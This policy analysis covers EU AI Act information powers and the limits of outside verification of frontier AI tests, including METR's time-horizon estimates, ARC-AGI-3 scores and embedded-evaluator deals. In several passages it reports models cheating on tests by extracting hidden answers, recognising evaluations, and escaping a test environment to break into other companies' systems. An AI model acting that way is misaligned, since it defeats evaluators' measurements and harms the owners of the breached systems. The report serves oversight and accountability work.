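The Commission can ask for more than the model report. Article 91 of the AI Act lets it request documents and any further information it needs to check whether a developer complies with the Act, even if the developer, like Meta, has not signed the code. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline of each request, and warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the information is insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92.

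A developer that breaks the AI Act can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). The Seville bureau has no comparable penalty for operators that ignore its questionnaires.

To use these powers well, the AI Office needs people who can design difficult tests and recognise weak ones. When the code appeared, the chairs praised the experts in the office's AI safety unit but said the unit should grow to 100 staff. They noted that Britain's AI Security Institute had recruited leading specialists by paying salaries that were unusually high for government. The chairs had drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 developers. However, the Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps),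 and the chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass that threshold within a few years. A small office could not examine hundreds of model reports closely.

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission to protect the confidential information it obtains, including trade secrets, and the code applies this requirement to everything that signatories send to the AI Office. In the steel dispute, confidentiality reduced the evidence available to the people writing the standard. Under the AI Act, the regulator can see the evidence but cannot freely share it with people who might disagree with its conclusions.

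### What an NGO can obtain

| Information | AI Office | Public and NGOs |
|---|---|---|
| Model report | Complete, apart from national security redactions | A summary, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks |
| Transcripts from evaluations | At least five random samples each, more on request | None required |
| Detailed description of the model's architecture | On request | None required |
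| Serious incidents | Initial report within 2 to 15 days | None required |
| Content used for training | Documentation on request | A "sufficiently detailed" summary |

The entries for the model report, transcripts, architecture and incidents come from the code, and the duty to publish a summary of the training content comes from the AI Act. Developers may leave sensitive commercial information out of the public summary of a model report, along with anything that would make their safeguards less effective. Leaving out the latter is often justified, since a detailed account of how testers got past a safeguard could help others do the same. Outsiders cannot tell whether a developer left out a dangerous method or an embarrassing result, but the AI Office can because it has both the full report and the summary.

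The code does not let NGOs see confidential data by signing a confidentiality agreement, as they now can in BREF groups. An NGO with enough technical expertise might qualify as an outside evaluator and get access to a model and some related information, but most NGOs could not do that work.

An NGO also cannot use the AI Office's public complaints tool to report that a developer has broken its duties on general-purpose models. According to Help Net Security, the tool excludes these duties, and a separate channel for them is open only to companies that build products on someone else's model. The AI Office also has an anonymous channel for whistleblowers, such as a developer's employees or contractors, so an NGO's most useful source may be an engineer who is willing to use it.

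An NGO could ask the Commission for a model report under the law on public access to EU documents, as the EEB did with the ceramics data. The NGO would probably find this harder than the EEB did, because the special rule on emissions into the environment does not cover results of tests for dangerous capabilities.

A dispute about the social media platform X gives some idea of how the Commission might respond. A journalist asked the Commission for the 2023 assessment of platform risks that X had to submit under a different law, the Digital Services Act. The Commission refused to consider whether it could release the report, citing X's commercial interests, an investigation and an audit. According to Digital Watch's *European Ombudsman criticises Commission over X risk report access*, the Ombudswoman found it unreasonable to presume that the whole report was secret without examining it. On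 that reasoning, the Commission should at least read a model report and consider releasing parts of it, though it could still release very little.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over developers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first requests for information later that month. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August.

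Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One concerned safety and security, including independent external evaluations and monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president responsible for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training content nor joined informal talks with the AI Office.

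It is not entirely clear how binding the requests were. Mondaq calls such requests legally binding, but according to Mätzler the documents were titled "Simple request for information". Under the rules for AI systems, as opposed to models, a company does not have to answer a simple request, though the Commission can fine it for a false or misleading answer. Article 91, which covers models, allows the Commission to require information, at least according to Mondaq's summary. If companies did not have to answer, the requests were more like a BREF questionnaire than the Commission's new powers suggest.

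By 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Arab48 says the replies were about safety and security. Mondaq's more detailed account links that number to copyright, so Arab48 may have merged the two sets. The Commission had not named the companies, and a request does not mean it suspects a breach.

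Security breaches by AI models had meanwhile given the Commission a reason to ask about safety. An OpenAI model had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic had disclosed that three of its models had breached real organisations during cybersecurity tests. On 11 September, Regnier said it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control, and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before. The Commission said it was in close contact with both companies, but would not comment on which versions of their models were available in the EU.

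## Frontier AI tests: what outsiders can check when developers hold the data

The EU code of practice requires developers to send the AI Office their test results, but a result means little without a record of how the tester obtained it. Two people can test the same model and reach opposite conclusions because one gave it better tools or counted its answers differently. Developers run many of the tests for dangerous capabilities themselves, and in those cases they hold the only complete record.

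### What a developer holds after a test

Suppose a developer tests whether a model can break into a simulated company network. The published score depends on at least six kinds of evaluation data.

| Evaluation data | What can go wrong if the developer leaves them out |
|---|---|
| Model version | The score may come from an earlier version, or from one whose safeguards made it refuse the task |
| Prompts and tools | A model may fail only because it had no program for scanning a network |
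| Number of attempts | "The model broke in" is true of one success in one attempt and of one success in 200 |
| Transcripts | Readers cannot tell whether the model lacked the skill, refused, or cheated |
| Scoring rules | A model that completes nine of ten steps scores 90% with partial credit and zero without it |
| Failed runs | The success rate rises if the developer drops runs that ended early |

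The number of attempts matters most when success is rare. If a model succeeds on 5% of attempts, a developer that tries once has a 95% chance of seeing it fail. An attacker who can try 50 times has about a 92% chance of at least one success.

Crashed runs are harder to judge. Suppose 40 of 100 runs succeed, 40 fail and 20 crash. The success rate is 40% if crashes count as failures and 50% if the developer drops them. A fault in the test software is a good reason to drop a run, but a run should count as a failure if the model crashed its own computer. Only someone who can examine the 20 crashed runs can tell how to count them.

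### Three time horizons for one model

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, showed in June how much a scoring rule can matter while estimating the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The time horizon is how long a person needs to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

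METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. METR normally scores cheating attempts as failures, but it also published results under two other scoring rules.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
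| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and the interval for the middle one extends to more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The two higher estimates are also far longer than the longest task in the test. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

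Counting cheating as failure is the most sensible rule for measuring whether the model can do the programming. But a model that exploits the test software to find a hidden answer has shown a skill that matters for cybersecurity, so readers need the cheating rate as well as the 11.3-hour figure.

METR ran these tests itself, so it did not have to rely on OpenAI's scores. OpenAI also gave METR the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) and a "railfree" version of the model, presumably one without the usual safeguards. Another evaluator would need the same access and METR's tasks to repeat the work. The public can compare the three estimates but cannot check whether METR classified each attempt correctly.

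Because the measurement was so uncertain, METR relied on other evidence to conclude that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It cited benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, so the conclusion that mattered most for safety depended partly on the developer's data.

### 62.7% or 99.9% on the same games

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for a later OpenAI model, released in September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that players must work out without instructions. One score comes from ARC Prize's standard setup, in which the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other comes from a setup that uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's reasoning between requests and compress long conversations.

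| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | With OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, but the gap is also large within each row, exceeding 80 percentage points at low effort.

ARC Prize treats the standard setup as the fair way to compare companies and the other setup as a measure of what a model can do with its developer's features. It labelled both results clearly, but later reports did not always include the labels. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison, which the site had itself published, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the standard setup, so it should have been compared with Astra's 62.7%.

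The higher score is usually more relevant to a regulator worried about misuse, because a malicious customer can use the same features as anyone else. The developer often knows best how to obtain that score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the company was puzzled by Sol's low scores and raised them by retaining its reasoning and compressing its conversations.

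OpenAI had a commercial reason to look for those settings. A developer has less reason to keep looking when it tests whether a model can help build a weapon, because a low score avoids the cost of extra safeguards. A regulator could ask for the settings used in dangerous-capability tests and compare them with those used for the scores the company advertises.

ARC Prize has published its testing code and some of the games, so outsiders with access to Astra and enough money can run a similar test. The standard run at maximum effort cost $26,098. Outsiders cannot reproduce the headline scores exactly, because those come from games that ARC Prize does not make public.

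Even ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning that OpenAI's features carry from one request to the next. This casts little doubt on the scores, since ARC Prize can count the moves and see whether the model solved the game, but it makes it harder to explain how the model solved it.

### Claude's ratings of its own work

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research and development that its Claude models "lead". The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, with people supervising the work. Anthropic noted that it had rated the work with its own models.

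Outsiders can verify very little of this. They would need a sample of the projects, the instructions given to the rating model, and ratings of the same projects by people outside Anthropic. Suppose Claude led 200 of 1,000 projects, people led the other 800, and the rating model misclassified a tenth of each group. It would count 180 of the 200 as led by Claude, plus 80 of the 800, so the index would show 26% instead of the true 20%.

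The index was under 1% in February, so the rating model can't have wrongly credited Claude with many of the projects that people led that month. If it had done so for a tenth of them, the index would have been around 10%. The model's mistakes could still have become more frequent by August, if Claude and the researchers were sharing more of the work and more projects were hard to classify.

The closest outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which used access to internal data and staff to examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the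 acceleration to AI.

The estimate included models that Anthropic had not released. The blogger thezvi wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding the latest internal models raised it from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Someone who saw only the public models could argue that one model had been an unusual leap and that the underlying pace had not changed. The missing results could change the conclusion, as could those of a clean factory that never returns its questionnaire.

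METR also reported that employees using the most capable internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This estimate came from interviews and informal polls, so it deserves the scepticism that METR had applied to an Anthropic staff survey in a May 2026 review. METR (2026) said the survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions.

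Readers cannot check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was able to publish its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, whereas readers of a BREF often do not.

### What evaluators can see

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, designs and runs its own tests, so it need not rely on developers' scores. It also tests models before their release, but it depends on developers to provide them because UK law does not require early access.

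METR's access has varied. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models that METR carried out without the companies' involvement. The companies could not have prevented these evaluations, because anyone can download the models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided more non-public information than in earlier evaluations. According to METR, these companies could decide which of that information became public but had no editorial control.

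In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to go further by "embedding" evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the team of six has office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes many of the terms.

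| Evaluator | What it can examine | Limits on access or publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings on risk |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
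| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems, for four months | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Narrower than the survey of misbehaviour that METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's tests of how models behave after training, for six weeks | Cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
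| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports criticism that this falls far short of the promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that apparently only two can talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that no standards existed for embedded evaluations, that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to other employees.

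OpenAI's assessments may still answer useful questions, such as whether its safeguards would detect a model secretly working against the company. The restrictions matter most when an outside assessor finds something unexpected. An employee can ask a colleague about it informally, but an assessor who has to request an interview reveals the line of inquiry to the company.

Generous access is also of limited use without time. When three outside researchers investigated OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face, they had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

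### Who chooses the evaluators, and who can dismiss them

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but companies give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic pays Accenture, another of its embedded evaluators, and the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this relationship with an open letter in which evaluators argued that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess.

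Evaluators have gained stronger rights to publish. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and said it had not changed its conclusions, but it warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Under its October agreement with Anthropic, METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

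Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation before publishing something it learned from an OpenAI employee, unless it can establish the fact independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm, Apollo can report the refusal. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but a cautious company could leave many true statements unconfirmed.

According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI also wants assessors to allow time to fix problems before publication. Such a delay is normal for a security flaw that others could exploit, but it is much less justified for a finding that a company ignored its own safety rules, because publishing that finding would not increase the danger.

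The programmes are voluntary, so either company can end the arrangement. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a procedure for resolving disputes, but an evaluator with no legal right of access has little to bargain with except publicity. This could discourage criticism, although METR's experience with Anthropic suggests that it need not. In May, METR concluded that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, and five months later Anthropic gave METR its highest level of access.

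METR then disagreed with Anthropic again. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's relationship with one company is weak evidence of how other companies would react, especially to a finding that delayed a profitable product.

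OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026 for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to external assessment. Whatever the reason, colleagues may now hesitate to volunteer information to evaluators, and a right to inspect documents can't fully replace what employees would have volunteered.

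### Trade secrets, misuse and leaked questions

In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's November report. He wrote that explaining exactly what had sped up Anthropic's research would reveal commercially sensitive information and could give others "a roadmap" to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

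The argument has some force because the harm would also fall on people outside Anthropic. But Anthropic would benefit from the same secrecy if the information were harmless, so its own judgement cannot settle whether the secrecy is justified. The same information can reveal both a competitive advantage and a public risk, as with a steel mill's energy use per tonne. Someone without a stake in the company could read the passages and decide whether each redaction was necessary. METR's right to challenge redactions partly allows this.

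The risk of misuse is a better reason to withhold details from the public than from a regulator. A transcript in which a model explains how to make a pathogen should not be published. The number of attempts, the success rate and the scoring rule are usually of little help to an attacker, so the developer can publish those and show the transcript only to a few specialists.

Test questions need protection for a different reason. A later model trained on them may remember the answers, and its score would then no longer measure the ability being tested. The evaluator may therefore want to hide its questions from the developer, while the developer wants to hide its model from the evaluator. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) treats both needs as a single problem. It notes that an advanced model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can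 cost tens of millions of dollars to produce.

If the evaluator sends its questions to the developer's servers, the developer can read them. The developer could hand over the model's weights instead, but then the evaluator could leak them. A secure computer that neither side controls alone would protect both the questions and the weights, but someone would have to build it and persuade both sides to trust it. A simpler precaution is to publish sample questions and keep the rest for later tests, as ARC Prize does with its games.

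Developers also have reason to worry about evaluators' security. METR's *Updates* records that attackers stole an access key for public models from METR in 2026 and later probed its systems. METR believed the attackers had not reached sensitive information. Working on the developer's premises reduces this risk but makes the evaluator more dependent on the company.

### Reporting standards, rights of access and audits

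A reporting standard would be the easiest remedy. It could require developers to publish the six kinds of data in the table at the start of this section, with a reason for each omission. Testers would not have to find the one correct method, provided they let readers see how much the choice matters, as METR did with its three time horizons and ARC Prize did with its two scores. But readers still could not tell whether a developer had run a test 50 times and reported only ten of the results.

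Legal protection would let more people look for such problems. According to Stanford HAI, developers' terms of service have barred outsiders from much safety research, including attempts to get past a model's safeguards. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a "safe harbour" that would protect research done in good faith. This would help people test products already on sale, but to examine unreleased models, raw reasoning or internal records they would still need a right of access like the one the European Commission now has.

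Governments could run more tests themselves. They can use classified information about weapons, and their funding does not depend on a developer's goodwill. But testing is expensive, and a government that tests only finished models will miss risks from models a company uses internally. METR wrote in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol that a test before release cannot show whether training has merely taught a model to evade monitoring. Finding that out requires access to the developer's internal systems.

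An audit can examine such systems, and Illinois will require audits from 2028. An auditor could compare a company's internal records with its published safety rules. According to thezvi, none of OpenAI's four assessments does this. To detect selective reporting, the auditor would need a list of all test runs, including abandoned ones, and the right to choose which employees to interview.

The FRONTIER Act, a US bill, would have outside experts evaluate whether companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. An article in Fortune (2026) argued that the bill would create a market for independent verification and attract engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. That market would need careful rules, because developers that can choose their auditors may prefer lenient ones. A regulator could instead assign the auditors and pay them from a levy on all developers.

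### Rerunning a test

A regulator that has a copy of a model can repeat a test under identical conditions, or change one condition at a time, as ARC Prize did with reasoning effort. Nobody can do this with a steelworks, because by the time an inspector measures the chimney's emissions again, the plant may be burning different fuel or making a different product.

The regulator still needs the exact version of the model and enough test runs, because its answers to the same question may vary. Some models also recognise tests, so good behaviour in a test may not predict behaviour elsewhere. METR, for example, observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. A factory's filter, by contrast, works the same way whether or not an inspector is present, although its operator may run it more carefully during an inspection.

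Comparison between companies is much weaker than in the BREF process. The EU code's safety chapter was written with about 5 to 15 developers in mind. The American 12% rule would not apply to so few, because US law bases the limit on the best five sources in an industry with fewer than 30. If there were ten developers, five would be half of them, so the limit would reflect middling performance as well as the best. Removing the companies' names would do little to protect their secrets, because people in the industry could easily guess who had produced which result.

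Models also change faster than factories. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express. METR published its review of the risks from the mid-July models on 5 November, when at least two newer ones existed. A yearly auditor could find that the company had already replaced the models in last year's report, so an audit law would also have to require developers to keep old versions and their test records.
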